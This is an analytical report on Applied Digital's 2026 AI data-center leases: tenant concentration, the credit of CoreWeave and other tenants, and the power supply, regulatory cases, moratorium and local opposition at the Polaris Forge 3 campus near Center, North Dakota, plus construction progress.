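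The lease that Applied Digital announced on 8 June covers 210 MW at Delta Forge 2 and is worth about $5.2 billion. Delta Forge 2 is a single building with about 40% more capacity than the company's standard 150 MW building, a noticeable change for a company that sells a repeatable design.

Everett (2026) reports in *Tuscaloosa County lands $3.2 billion data center* that Delta Forge 2 is in Brookwood, Alabama. Applied Digital will pay local public bodies $13.5 million a year for 20 years once the campus is in service. The tenant's base term is 15 years. If the tenant left at the end of that term, Applied Digital would still owe $67.5 million for the remaining five years, unless the lease passes that cost on.

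Applied Digital has room to expand at Brookwood, where it has acquired about 1,283 acres. The county's development authority has approved tax relief for a campus of only 160 acres, and any expansion would need a new agreement with the authority.

In its July results, Applied Digital (2026) attributed all three of these campuses to a single customer that "has now chosen us three times in a row". The company's annual report lists its tenants by type and does not link the campuses to one company, which may be why some press reports treat them as having different tenants.

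### Why a tenant would sign again

A hyperscaler normally checks that the power supply, cooling and backup equipment in a landlord's design will suit its computers before it commits them to the building. Applied Digital says major hyperscalers have qualified its standard design, so a tenant that has done these checks once can reuse most of the work at the next campus.

Repeat leases also take less paperwork. Applied Digital says it has master service agreements and master telecom service agreements with leading hyperscalers. A master agreement usually settles general terms, such as liability and service standards, so the parties can add a site by agreeing on its size, price and dates. The company does not name the hyperscalers, but its repeat tenant pays almost the same average rent per megawatt at all three campuses, which suggests the parties worked from a common template.

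The tenant was probably in a hurry too. When Applied Digital (2026) published its quarterly results on 8 April, Cummins said reported yearly investment by the largest American hyperscalers had risen from about $400 billion to nearly $700 billion in three months. A company trying to spend its share of that money needs sites with power, and it can move faster with a landlord it has already vetted.

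The three campuses are in different states, so a late power line or a lost permit at one should not delay the others. But Applied Digital is the landlord at all three, so if it ran short of money or found a fault in its standard design, the tenant could face delays at every campus.

### Who the tenant might be

Unnamed tenants are common in this business. Hut 8, a competitor of Applied Digital, has leased 352 MW of IT capacity in the first phase of a 1 GW Texas campus to a tenant that King & Spalding, a law firm that worked on the project, describes as "confidential" and "high-investment-grade". A hyperscaler may ask for secrecy because competitors could use its name to work out how much computing it is adding and where, and landowners could raise their prices.

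Hawkins (2026) reported in *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* that nondisclosure agreements also covered the talks in Boyce between a technology company and several local and state officials, and that the project surprised residents. In Brookwood, according to Tuscaloosa Thread, even the landlord was unknown until a state permit identified the applicant as an Applied Digital subsidiary. By then, city officials had neither confirmed nor denied that a data center was coming.

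Local officials have since named the Brookwood tenant as Kayvens LLC, Everett reported in September. The name does not identify the hyperscaler, because large companies often act through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, and public reporting has not connected Kayvens to a parent.

The name also doesn't show whether the hyperscaler itself is bound to pay the rent. Applied Digital has not said whether Kayvens signed the lease or only owns the computers and claims the tax relief while its parent holds the lease.

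The Delta Forge 1 tenant remains unidentified, though the description "high investment-grade" narrows the possibilities a little. Applied Digital called the tenant its second American investment-grade hyperscaler, which rules out CoreWeave and the company at Polaris Forge 2. If that company is Oracle, the obvious candidates are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet. All four have long had better credit ratings than Oracle, which would explain why Applied Digital uses "high" for this tenant but not for the one at Polaris Forge 2. The description doesn't indicate which of the four it is.

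Any of the four could afford the rent, so knowing the tenant's name would be more useful for judging how badly the tenant needs the space. The four differ in how much space they build for themselves and in how well their AI businesses are doing.

### How much rent depends on each tenant

The table shows each tenant's share of Applied Digital's contracted revenue, meaning the total rent due over the base lease terms. The percentages are calculated from the lease values and rounded.

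| After the lease at | Contracted revenue | Repeat tenant | CoreWeave | Polaris Forge 2 tenant | Investment-grade share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 2, October 2025 | $16.0 billion | none | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| Delta Forge 1, April 2026 | $23.5 billion | 32% | 47% | 21% | 53% |
| Polaris Forge 3, May 2026 | $31.0 billion | 48% | 35% | 16% | 65% |
| Delta Forge 2, June 2026 | $36.2 billion | 56% | 30% | 14% | 70% |

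Applied Digital's May figure of "approximately 65%" can be calculated from the last column. The repeat tenant's two leases, worth $15 billion in total, and the $5 billion Polaris Forge 2 lease made up $20 billion of the $31 billion, or 64.5%. By June the share was about 70%, according to Asianet Newsable's *APLD Stock Surges Nearly 9% After Hours*.

Applied Digital counted all of CoreWeave's rent as below investment grade, even though CoreWeave had by then moved about half of its 400 MW to a subsidiary with better-rated debt. Counting that half as investment grade would have raised the May share from 65% to about 82%, so the company chose the more cautious figure.

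The repeat tenant improved the portfolio's average credit quality but also made the portfolio more concentrated. When Applied Digital announced the Delta Forge 1 lease, it said the new tenant further diversified its customer base, which was true in April. The next two leases partly reversed that diversification.

A standard measure of concentration is the number of equal-sized tenants that would give the same concentration, calculated as one divided by the sum of the tenants' squared shares. That number rose from 1.8 to 2.7 with the Delta Forge 1 lease, then fell to 2.6 in May and 2.4 in June.

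If the tenant in November's 150 MW lease was a fourth company, the measure rose to 3.0 and the repeat tenant's share fell to 49%. If it was the repeat tenant, the measure fell to 2.2 and that tenant's share rose to 62%. According to Faisal, Applied Digital described the customer only as a "tier-one" investment-grade hyperscaler. Applied Digital had advertised the repeat relationship in May and June, so a different company seems somewhat more likely.

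Scott places the November lease at Polaris Forge 1, where CoreWeave had already leased all 400 MW. Applied Digital's contracted revenue rose by roughly the full value of the new lease, so the new tenant does not seem to have replaced CoreWeave. Scott also puts CoreWeave's share at about a quarter, which fits $11 billion out of $41.6 billion. If he has the right campus, Applied Digital must be adding capacity there.

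#### What dependence on one tenant could do

Once all three of its campuses are open, the repeat tenant will owe an average of about $1.35 billion a year. Its leases allow it to leave over long delays, so if its plans changed before they open, Applied Digital could lose its tenant at three unfinished campuses at once. The tenant could also use its size to bargain, for example by asking for a concession at one campus while negotiating a lease at another.

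But the tenant also depends on Applied Digital. It is counting on 810 MW from a fairly small company and would have trouble replacing that much capacity quickly. If one building were a few months late, the tenant might rather wait than damage a landlord that was still building the other two campuses.

A strong tenant can help a landlord borrow for other projects. Data Center Frontier's *300 MW Hyperscaler Lease Validates Applied Digital’s AI Infrastructure Financing Model* linked the Delta Forge 1 lease to as much as $600 million in new funding. Applied Digital planned to use up to half of that on a building for CoreWeave.

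The repeat tenant is not paying rent yet. CoreWeave, the tenant with the weakest credit, paid all of the $99.8 million in base rent that Applied Digital earned from its AI buildings in the year to May 2026.

### What the repeat business is evidence of

Cummins presents the repeat leases as a sign of the tenant's confidence, and that reading has some merit. A hyperscaler can inspect a landlord's sites and talk to its suppliers. This tenant could also look at Polaris Forge 1, where Applied Digital opened a 100 MW liquid-cooled building for CoreWeave on schedule in October 2025. If it had found serious problems while negotiating or planning Delta Forge 1, it could have stopped after one campus.

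The tenant also takes a risk, because if Applied Digital fails to deliver, the tenant may have billions of dollars' worth of chips on order and nowhere to put them. Taking that risk at three campuses just to reduce paperwork would be careless.

Still, the tenant signed for Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2 before receiving any building from Applied Digital. Its first is due in mid-2027. It therefore had no experience of moving in or of how the company handles a breakdown, whereas repeat customers have usually tried the product and liked it.

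The three leases may not reflect separate decisions, because the tenant may have been discussing all three campuses before it signed for any of them. On 8 April, two weeks before the tenant signed for Delta Forge 1, Applied Digital said it was marketing four sites: Delta Forge 1, another in North Dakota and two in states it did not name. It described some of the negotiations as advanced. Tuscaloosa Thread also found that Applied Digital's Brookwood subsidiary dated from April.

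If so, the leases look more like one purchase of 810 MW, signed in three parts as each site became ready. That would still show a lot of confidence in Applied Digital, but the later leases would be weak evidence that the tenant was happy with the first.

Price could also explain the pattern. Hut 8's lease in Texas is worth $9.8 billion over 15 years, or about $1.86 million per megawatt a year, roughly 11% more than the repeat tenant pays Applied Digital. The buildings and terms may differ too much for a fair comparison. But if the repeat tenant thought Applied Digital was cheap, it had reason to lease as much space as it could before rents rose.

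Another lease signed after Delta Forge 1 opens would be much better evidence that the tenant is satisfied, because by then the tenant would know whether the building worked and whether Applied Digital had kept to its schedule.

### Oracle and the hyperscalers' spending

Applied Digital has not named the Polaris Forge 2 tenant, but its electricity supplier, Cass County Electric, has. Paul Matthys wrote in an editorial for the cooperative's members that Oracle had signed a 15-year lease there. Oracle will control the computers and the staff who run them, while Applied Digital keeps control of the building. The cooperative is not a party to the lease, but it has to plan the power supply, so it would probably know who the customer is. Its figure of about 280 MW for the campus is also consistent with the 200 MW that Applied Digital has leased out, once cooling and losses are included.

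Oracle's lease is the smallest of the three tenants' commitments, at 14% of contracted revenue in June. That could change if Oracle used its right of first refusal over another 800 MW at the campus.

Buchbinder forecasts negative free cash flow for the six biggest American hyperscalers in 2026 and 2027. If that is right, even the largest hyperscalers may be short of spare cash. A profitable company can have negative free cash flow if it is building quickly enough.

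This does not make the signed rent much less safe. The repeat tenant's $1.35 billion a year is about 0.2% of the nearly $700 billion that Cummins cited for the largest hyperscalers together. Even for a company with only a tenth of that spending, the rent would be about 2% of its yearly investment. Such a company could pay the rent by slightly slowing its own construction.

The forecast matters more for leases that Applied Digital has yet to sign, and for unfinished buildings that a tenant might be able to abandon after a long delay. A hyperscaler that has to conserve cash will look for savings there before it stops paying for a building full of working computers.

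Tight cash could also lead hyperscalers to rent more. Delta Forge 1 and Delta Forge 2 will cost about $6.8 billion to develop, according to figures from their host states and counties. Applied Digital has to raise that money, and the tenant will pay it back gradually through rent. This suits a company that can afford the yearly payments but has other uses for its cash now. It is riskier for Applied Digital if lenders become nervous about the whole sector.

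### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the tenant most likely to have trouble paying. In April 2026, Applied Digital gave CoreWeave's credit rating as BB, two steps below investment grade. CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy AI chips, so it needs willing lenders and customers who keep paying.

The restructuring in March was meant to make part of CoreWeave's rent safer. A subsidiary became the tenant for about half of CoreWeave's space at Polaris Forge 1. CoreWeave was refinancing debt through that subsidiary, and the debt was rated A3, well within investment grade.

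A subsidiary's debt can get a better rating than its parent's if the subsidiary has its own customer contracts and the parent's other creditors cannot easily reach the subsidiary's money. The A3 rating applies to the debt, and the lease is unrated. But a borrower of this kind usually pays its running costs, including rent, before its lenders, because it cannot earn anything from its computers without a building. If CoreWeave's subsidiary works that way, the rating is encouraging for the landlord too.

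Applied Digital calls its guaranties from CoreWeave both "unconditional" and "springing", which probably means that CoreWeave would owe the full amount once the guaranties took effect. Their weakness is that they may well take effect when CoreWeave itself is short of money.

The bank's $50 million letter of credit does not have this problem, but it covers only the 100 MW building, where base rent was $44.1 million in the quarter to May. The letter would replace a little over three months of that rent.

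About 200 MW of CoreWeave's leased capacity still depends directly on the parent company. That includes the 150 MW Building 4. Applied Digital and CoreWeave plan to move its lease to a CoreWeave subsidiary if the subsidiary obtains an investment-grade rating. Applied Digital describes this plan as a memorandum of understanding, which is usually a statement of intent and may not bind either side.

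#### CoreWeave's credit in late 2026

By November, investors were worried. Scott reported that CoreWeave expected to pay between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion in interest in the fourth quarter. At that rate, it would pay about $4.4 billion a year, six times the average yearly rent on all its space at Polaris Forge 1.

CoreWeave's 2031 bonds yield close to 18%, a figure Scott repeated from other reports. If safe bonds yield about 4% and investors would recover 40% of their money after a default, that yield implies roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because investors also demand extra return for holding a risky bond, but it is still high for a tenant with a 15-year lease.

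Scott argues that the take-or-pay terms limit Applied Digital's direct exposure and that the real danger is CoreWeave's lenders withdrawing support. The two risks are hard to separate, because an insolvent tenant could not make the payments those terms require.

American bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt tenant reject a lease and caps the landlord's claim for lost future rent at the greater of one year's rent or 15% of the rent for the remaining term, up to three years' worth. If CoreWeave rejected all its leases near the start, Applied Digital could claim about $1.65 billion of the $11 billion, and might recover only part of that.

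If CoreWeave failed, Applied Digital would get the buildings back and could lease them again. A finished, powered data center would be easier to fill than an unfinished one, and rents for new leases have been rising. If power were scarce, Applied Digital might find a tenant with better credit at a higher rent. But CoreWeave would be most likely to fail in a slump in demand for AI computing, when other tenants would also be cutting back and the space would be worth less.

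## Power and local consent for the campus near Center, North Dakota

Applied Digital needs about 430 MW from the grid and local permission to build before it can collect rent at Polaris Forge 3. In May, the company gave the campus's location only as "a northern state". On 22 June, MDU Resources gave it as near Center, a small city in Oliver County, northwest of Bismarck (*Montana-Dakota Utilities Announces Electric Service Agreement with Applied Digital*, 2026). MDU Resources owns Montana-Dakota Utilities, which plans to supply the power.

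The May announcement was vague about the campus's location, but this hid the site from investors more than from people in Oliver County, who already knew about it. Residents had started a petition against Applied Digital's plans in February. On 7 May, two weeks before the lease, the local newspaper began printing notices of hearings about a data center on Section 24, a square mile of farmland west of the city.

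### Connecting the campus to the grid

Montana-Dakota's 345-kilovolt (kV) line from Coyote Station, a coal-fired power plant, to Center runs along the north side of the property and has been in service since 1980. A line of that voltage can carry hundreds of megawatts. The distribution lines that supply farms and homes run at much lower voltages and could not support a campus of this size.

In testimony accompanying Montana-Dakota Utilities' *Application for Permanent Authority* (2026), Darcy Neigum, the utility's vice president of energy supply, said it would connect a new branch to the existing line and build a switching substation on or near the property. The substation will let operators isolate a faulty stretch of line while the rest keeps running. Applied Digital will take its power at the full 345 kV.

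A load of 430 MW also affects the network around it, so the utility plans further work:

- about 15 miles of new 345 kV line from the switching substation to the Nelson Lake Substation;
- extra equipment at Nelson Lake, where the new line ends;
- upgrades to the existing line between Coyote Station and Center;
- changes to that line's remedial action scheme, an automatic system that protects the grid when something fails.

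Only the switching substation and the changes to the protection scheme have to be ready before permanent service can begin. The utility expects to finish the rest in 2029.

Applied Digital expects to finish delivering the campus in the second half of 2028, before the utility completes the new line. Neigum's testimony does not give the first stage's capacity. The second building can open on time if the first stage can carry the full 430 MW and the later work only makes the supply more robust. If the first stage can carry only enough for one building, the finished second building could wait months for power. The electric service agreement allows for such a delay because it makes the 430 MW maximum "subject to the availability of Company's facilities".

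Montana-Dakota estimates that the upgrades will cost $110 million and plans to charge Applied Digital for all of it. That estimate may be low. Near Harwood, where Applied Digital is building Polaris Forge 2, the cost of a substation and power line rose from $75 million to $110 million, according to States Newsroom. The line there is only about a mile long, so the same amount has to cover more at Center, although the two projects may need different equipment. Even if the Center work cost 50% more than estimated, the total would be about 2% of the $7.5 billion in base rent, so a delay would probably hurt Applied Digital more than the extra cost.

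Applied Digital may also be able to pay gradually. Montana-Dakota's tariff normally requires such customers to contribute to construction costs in advance, but the utility has asked the state to waive that rule. It would instead recover the money through a separate facility service agreement and earn a return on its investment. This would work much like a loan, which would help a company paying for several campuses at once.

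The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the regional grid and power market, has approved the utility's study of these upgrades. On 7 July, it shared the results with other companies that use the grid. The approval removed one of the main technical obstacles, but the utility still has to build all of the upgrades.

### The electric service agreement

An Applied Digital subsidiary, APLD BIS-01 LLC, signed the agreement with Montana-Dakota on 17 June, four weeks after the lease. Applied Digital therefore counted the campus's 300 MW toward its gigawatt before it had a power contract for the site. This was the two companies' third agreement under the same tariff, after two for Ellendale, and they were probably well into negotiations by May. Even so, the power supply was less certain than it would have been with a signed contract.

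The public copy of the electric service agreement, in Montana-Dakota Utilities' *Approval of an Electric Service Agreement* (2026), sets a maximum of 430 MW and a term of 15 years but leaves out the prices. Applied Digital has to pay for energy from the market or from other suppliers, so the contract does not protect it from rising power prices. The tenant should reimburse most of that cost under the lease.

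Applied Digital is also responsible for capacity, which is separate from energy. MISO requires companies that supply customers to show they have enough generating capacity to meet peak demand, plus a reserve. For Polaris Forge 3, Applied Digital can meet this requirement with capacity credits, or by registering its own generators and its ability to cut demand as resources MISO can call on. If a registered resource fails to perform when called on, Applied Digital normally pays the penalties.

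When those arrangements cover the campus's full requirement, Montana-Dakota must treat the campus's supply as firm and can cut it only when MISO or another reliability authority orders cuts to firm customers in an emergency. When the arrangements don't cover the full requirement, Applied Digital must reduce its draw from the grid to an agreed level if MISO declares an emergency or calls on the registered resources. It can keep the computers running on its own generators, because the agreement limits only what the campus takes from the grid.

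Montana-Dakota has given up its usual right under this tariff to interrupt service to the campus to reduce operating costs or relieve congestion. That is valuable for AI computing, which tolerates interruptions less well than cryptocurrency mining. Minot Daily News' *Data center developer invests east, looks west* (2026) quotes Paul Matthys of Cass County Electric describing the Harwood data center as "first off and last on" in a disruption. The terms at Center look better for the tenant, but they set no yearly limit on the number or length of emergency interruptions.

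Montana-Dakota does not have to compensate Applied Digital for an interruption unless the utility was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. If the lease gives the tenant credits for lost power, Applied Digital may have to absorb them itself. Montana-Dakota may also end the agreement, and with it the power supply, if Applied Digital misses a capacity payment and does not pay within 15 days of a written notice, though amounts in genuine dispute have some protection.

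#### A shorter term than the lease may need

The agreement's 15-year term begins when service starts or on 28 August 2027, whichever is later. If service starts on time, the agreement will end in August 2042. But the second building's lease will probably last until the second half of 2043, so Applied Digital would have to arrange power for roughly the last year of the lease.

The tenant's renewal options make the mismatch larger, because extending the power agreement requires state approval and the consent of both Applied Digital and Montana-Dakota. A utility would have little reason to turn away such a large customer after building a substation for it, so the campus probably won't lose power in 2042. But the new terms could be worse, and Applied Digital will have to negotiate them with the utility while a tenant occupies the campus.

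#### What has to happen before service starts

Montana-Dakota is not obligated to supply the campus until several conditions are met. The North Dakota Public Service Commission must approve the agreement, grant a tariff exception for its 15-year term, and certify Montana-Dakota as the supplier. The utility must complete enough of the new equipment to provide service and obtain any federal approvals it considers necessary. MISO's approval of the upgrade study was another condition. The public copy appears to omit two more conditions.

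Montana-Dakota can waive an unmet condition. If any conditions are still unmet after 31 July 2028, either company can withdraw on 30 days' notice. That date is 11 months after the planned first operations in August 2027, so a delay long enough to trigger this right would already have jeopardized the lease.

If the state commission refused approval, the companies would have to discuss an appeal within ten business days. If both chose to appeal, Montana-Dakota could not withdraw because of the refusal until the appeal ended. But Applied Digital cannot force Montana-Dakota to appeal.

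### The state cases and the rival cooperative

The commission is considering the project in two cases. PU-26-235 concerns the electric service agreement. PU-26-236 concerns whether Montana-Dakota should be the supplier, because Roughrider Electric, a customer-owned cooperative, also operates in the area and told the commission it intended to protest.

When more than one utility could serve a site, the commission uses a ten-factor test to choose between them. Montana-Dakota Utilities addressed each factor in July.

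| Factor | Montana-Dakota's answer |
|---|---|
| The customer's preference | Applied Digital asked for Montana-Dakota |
| Suppliers in the area | Montana-Dakota and Roughrider |
| Existing lines within two miles | It has 115 kV and 345 kV lines; it believes Roughrider has only distribution lines |
| Existing customers within two miles | It has none; it believes Roughrider has some, but no very large ones |
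| Reliability | It does not know how Roughrider's record compares |
| Cost of service | Its 345 kV line has the capacity, and Applied Digital will pay for additions |
| Orderly development of the network | Using the existing line reduces the amount of new construction |
| Wasteful duplication | None, because Roughrider has no line nearby that could carry the load |
| Likely inclusion in a city | Not likely |
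| Interference with the other supplier | None |

Montana-Dakota's best argument is the line beside the property. The nearest alternative the utility identifies is a 115 kV line about three miles away, owned by Basin Electric, another cooperative. Neigum believes that line could carry only part of the load. Roughrider would also need a new MISO study, which would have a lower priority than the one MISO has already approved. Changing suppliers now would therefore make an August 2027 opening much less likely.

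The other answers are less persuasive. Roughrider, unlike Montana-Dakota, has customers nearby, and Montana-Dakota offered no evidence that its service is more reliable. Its cost argument is weaker than it first seems, because Roughrider might also be able to charge Applied Digital for any lines it had to build. These answers come from only one side, and Neigum acknowledged not knowing how Roughrider would serve the campus.

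The cases were still pending in late July, when their status was last clear. Beach (2026) reported in *North Dakota utility regulators take up MDU rate increase, data center cases* that people had until 7 September to object to the plan to extend service, and that objections could lead to a hearing. Innovative Energy Alliance, a group of cooperatives that includes Roughrider, had already said in a letter that it would protest.

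A similar dispute at Ellendale is mildly encouraging for Applied Digital. Montana-Dakota applied to serve the company there in September 2022, according to the North Dakota Public Service Commission. A cooperative protested in October, and the commission issued its order in February 2023. Montana-Dakota now serves the campus. When the utility applied for two more connections in November 2023, Dakota Valley Electric Cooperative agreed not to protest, according to the commission's *Notice of Opportunity for Consolidated Hearing*.

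Those cases also give a rough idea of timing. The North Dakota Public Service Commission's *Order* (2024) on a change to an earlier Applied Digital power agreement came just over three months after the utility filed the change. At that speed, the commission would decide on the Polaris Forge 3 agreement in early October 2026. If the protest took five months to resolve, as it did at Ellendale, the commission would rule on the supplier around mid-December.

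Either date should leave time to build the switching substation. Near Harwood, the power cooperative Minnkota expected to build its substation and short line in about six months. If Montana-Dakota needed as long, it would have to start by about February 2027 to be ready for August. A December hearing would still allow that, but an appeal that lasted into spring could push completion past August.

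### The county's moratorium

The state commission can decide who supplies power to the campus, but it has almost no say over where Applied Digital builds it. Data center developers in North Dakota need only local permits before construction, and the state does no formal environmental review, according to North Dakota Monitor's *Data center dilemma* (2026). In the last legislative session, Applied Digital opposed a bill that would have required developers to get a state certificate before building. Lawmakers turned the bill into a study of large electricity users.

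Local governments therefore had the main decision. Oliver County adopted a moratorium on data centers in December 2024, lifted it in March 2025, then adopted another for 90 days in May 2025, according to *North Dakota Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of local bans. The county was supposed to write rules for data centers during these pauses, but had not adopted any by February 2026.

Applied Digital held an information meeting in Center in March 2026. The next day, the county commission voted for a third moratorium, this time for 180 days. The inventory dates that vote to 13 March, so the moratorium would have lasted until 9 September. Some residents wanted up to three years. Neighboring Mercer County had just adopted a one-year moratorium.

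Oliver County's moratorium lasted 48 days. All three commissioners voted to lift it on 30 April, according to minutes in the Center Republican (2026), so it was not in force when the tenant signed the lease on 20 May.

The county still had no finished rules for data centers when the commissioners voted to lift the moratorium early, and the minutes give no reason for the decision. Commissioner Bradley Dahl asked at the meeting whether there were any ordinances to consider. The planning board had received two proposals earlier that evening but had not had time to review them. The commissioners later met privately for 11 minutes about "reasonably predictable litigation", but the minutes do not link this to the data center.

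### Rezoning the site

Section 24 was zoned for agriculture, so a data center there needed a zoning change. The Center Republican's *Public Notices* (2026) show that Applied Digital's project had two possible ways to get one.

The first route went through the city of Center, whose planning commission scheduled a hearing for 18 May on annexing the site and zoning it for industry. Since the site is several miles outside the city, the petition also asked Center to annex a connecting strip of land 40 feet wide and about three and a half miles long. The second route left the site in the county, and Oliver County's planning commission scheduled a hearing for 19 May on rezoning the whole section from agricultural to industrial. The county commissioners were due to consider its recommendation immediately afterward.

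Applied Digital signed and announced the lease the next day. The timing suggests that the parties were waiting for the zoning decision, or at least wanted to hear how the meetings went.

How the two bodies voted is unclear. Later evidence points to the county route, because Neigum testified in July that the campus was unlikely to become part of any city in the foreseeable future. By September, Dave Nehring, Applied Digital's director of local and regional affairs, was referring to "what we're building west of Center", according to KFGO's *Officials tout population growth, larger tax base, other benefits of data centers* (2026). His remark suggests that the county didn't refuse, but it doesn't establish which permits the company holds or on what conditions.

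The county was still changing its rules after the rezoning hearing. On 28 May, its planning board was due to consider new provisions on public hearings and "avoidance zones" for data centers and other industrial projects. These may not apply to Polaris Forge 3, depending on when the county adopts them and how it treats existing applications. Residents who had hoped the moratorium would produce protections before a developer arrived had reason to be disappointed.

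### Residents' objections and the replies

The residents' petition, *Oliver County*, dates from 21 February and shows 918 signatures, a large number for a county of fewer than 2,000 people. People from elsewhere could sign too. In it, residents ask for a six-month moratorium, almost exactly what the commissioners adopted and then cut short. They do not ask for a permanent ban, and they acknowledge the rights of landowners who had agreed to deal with Applied Digital.

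The petitioners' main complaint is the loss of farmland and quiet countryside. Polaris Forge 3 would occupy a 640-acre site, and they think such land can never return to farming. They also object to the noise, lights and truck traffic that neighbors would face. Mike Henke, a local farmer, argued for a moratorium at a county hearing on 26 February.

#### Water

Applied Digital has a good answer to the concern about water. It advertises "waterless cooling", which removes heat without continually evaporating water. Liquid circulates through a sealed system, picks up heat from the computers and releases it to the outside air, as a car radiator does. Company officials told residents near Harwood that trucks bring in the coolant and that the buildings use very little water.

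In KSJB's *Applied Digital Answers Ellendale AI Data Center Questions on Roads and Water* (2026), a company executive described a similar closed loop at Ellendale and said that ponds and drains handle rainwater running off the site. The North Dakota Department of Commerce's *Applied Digital* argues that communities often wrongly assume data centers use a lot of water. A closed loop still needs an initial fill and some maintenance, and the campus will need water for its staff, but it should use far less water than a data center of the same size that relies on evaporative cooling.

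#### Noise

The response to criticism about noise is less convincing. At an energy conference in September, Nehring and Stacy Tschider, the chief executive of Rainbow Energy Center, rejected that criticism, and Nehring blamed social media for misinformation. KFGO's account of the discussion includes no sound measurements. Releasing heat to the air usually requires many fans, so a design that saves water can still be noisy.

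Noise from the Atlas Power data center in Williston, North Dakota, led to a lawsuit. The surrounding county, Williams County, now requires a noise study for new data centers and keeps them at least a mile from homes. The Williston case gives residents near Center reason to worry about noise and to want written limits before construction, but Atlas is a different company with a different site, so its problems do not show that Polaris Forge 3 will be too loud.

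#### Electricity bills

Montana-Dakota says its other customers will not pay for the facilities that serve Polaris Forge 3. It also says large electricity users have saved its North Dakota customers $45.4 million over three years, partly because Applied Digital uses the region's surplus wind power at Ellendale. The benefit at Center could be smaller or larger, depending on the price and supply of power there.

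The promise is clearer about the cost of connecting the campus than about the campus's effect on the regional market. Montana-Dakota did not serve the Williston data center, but Travis Jacobson, the utility's vice president for regulatory affairs, told lawmakers that the data center's power use had congested transmission lines and affected the utility. Montana-Dakota customers then paid an extra charge toward a legal dispute over the problem. MISO's review should reduce the risk of a similar problem at Center, but it cannot guarantee that adding 430 MW of demand will leave market prices unchanged.

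On 30 June, four days after filing the Polaris Forge 3 agreement, Montana-Dakota asked for a 14.5% rate increase. In August, the commission approved a temporary increase of about $12.90 a month for a typical household, as Beach (2026) reported in *North Dakota regulators approve short-term electric rate increase for MDU*. Jacobson attributed the request to labor, maintenance and other investments and told lawmakers that data centers had nothing to do with it. That may well be true, but the timing was awkward for the utility because residents had heard that a data center would help with their bills.

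#### Taxes and jobs

Supporters mostly argue that the county will gain more than it loses. Applied Digital expects about 200 full-time jobs at Polaris Forge 3. Nehring predicts that the company will be North Dakota's largest property taxpayer by 2028 or 2029. It would pay more than $25 million a year across its sites in the state, though Oliver County would receive only part of that.

The city of Ellendale annexed Applied Digital's property in early 2025, and Mayor Don Flaherty expects its taxable value to grow more than tenfold from $3.5 million over the next several years. Flaherty said the extra revenue lets the city freeze utility rates, but acknowledged that the project had strained the town of about 1,100 people. If Polaris Forge 3 stays outside Center's city limits, Center will not get the same direct boost to its tax base, even though many of the new workers may live there.

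Tschider thinks North Dakota should be "laying out the red carpet" for data centers. Rainbow owns the state's largest coal-fired power plant, so it stands to benefit from new demand for electricity. The farmers and homeowners beside Section 24 would bear more of the disruption, and county tax revenue might not compensate them.

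## How much of the contracted capacity has been built

Applied Digital had about 100 MW of AI data centers in service on 31 May 2026 and 250 MW by early October, all at Polaris Forge 1 and leased to CoreWeave. *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2027 Earnings* (Pawar, 2026) puts the contracted total, counting the June lease at Delta Forge 2, at 1,410 MW in May and the same on 31 August. Operating capacity rose from 7% to 18% of the contracted total in about four months. The 150 MW lease in November lowered the share to 16%, with operating capacity unchanged.

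### From a signed lease to rent

A data center goes through five stages before it earns rent:

1. Site control: the developer buys the land, or an option on it, and obtains the zoning.
2. Power: a utility agrees to supply the site and builds whatever lines and substations it needs.
3. Construction: contractors put up the building and install its electrical and cooling equipment.
4. Ready for service: the developer hands over a data hall once it has power and has passed its tests, according to Moadel (2026), in *Applied Digital Falls 4% Despite Bringing 75 MW Online at Polaris Forge*.
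5. Rent: the tenant begins to owe rent on the capacity it has received.

The stages overlap, and a tenant can sign a lease at almost any of them. Work on the 100 MW building at Polaris Forge 1 was well under way before CoreWeave leased it, while the tenant at Polaris Forge 3 signed before the campus had a power contract. Contracted capacity may therefore be in a nearly finished building or planned for a site where construction hasn't started.

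Rent seems to start soon after a building is ready. The 100 MW building opened in October 2025, and its base rent for the year to May 2026 equaled about 6.8 months of rent at the rate of the final quarter, when it was fully operating. Because Applied Digital books the rent evenly, this is the amount it would have earned if rent on the full 100 MW had started in early November. The company may have opened the building in stages that autumn, or rent may have started a few weeks after opening.

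### Where each campus stands

The delivery dates in this table are the company's own. Most come from its annual report, published in July.

| Campus | Contracted | In service | State of the rest | Expected delivery of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1 | 400 MW | 250 MW | One 150 MW building under construction | First half of 2027 |
| Polaris Forge 2 | 200 MW | None | Under construction since August 2025 | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
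| Delta Forge 1 | 300 MW | None | Under construction since January 2026 | Mid-2027 to first half of 2028 |
| Polaris Forge 3 | 300 MW | None | Under construction by July 2026 | August 2027 to second half of 2028 |
| Delta Forge 2 | 210 MW | None | Under construction by July 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| November 2026 lease | 150 MW | None | Company named no campus | From first half of 2028 |

If Scott is right that the November lease is at Polaris Forge 1, the power supply there could be tight. Applied Digital told investors in October 2025 that new transmission would let the campus grow beyond 1 GW between 2028 and 2030, according to AllMind's *APLD Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. A tenant expecting its first capacity in early 2028 would need power at the very start of that period, although supplying 150 MW may not require the whole upgrade.

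"Under construction" covers everything from earthworks to final testing, and Applied Digital does not publish a percentage of completion for each campus, but its spending gives a rough idea of progress. The company put about $4.2 billion into its AI data centers in the three years to May 2026. Its capital spending in the next quarter was about $2.07 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital beats Q1 2027 expectations with 432% revenue surge* (2026). If nearly all of that also went into AI campuses, the total was about $6.2 billion by the end of August.

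The published budgets for the two Delta Forge campuses work out at $12 million to $15 million per megawatt. At those prices, the 250 MW at Polaris Forge 1 would have cost $3 billion to $3.8 billion, leaving roughly $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion for the other 1,160 MW, or 14% to 23% of their likely cost. The estimate is crude because equipment deposits can be paid before the work is done and contractors can be paid after it. Still, it suggests that most of the construction for the capacity counted in the May milestone had yet to happen at the end of August.

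The pace of spending is more encouraging. At the same prices, $2.07 billion a quarter would pay for about 550 to 690 MW a year, close to management's target of more than 600 MW for the 12 months from October.

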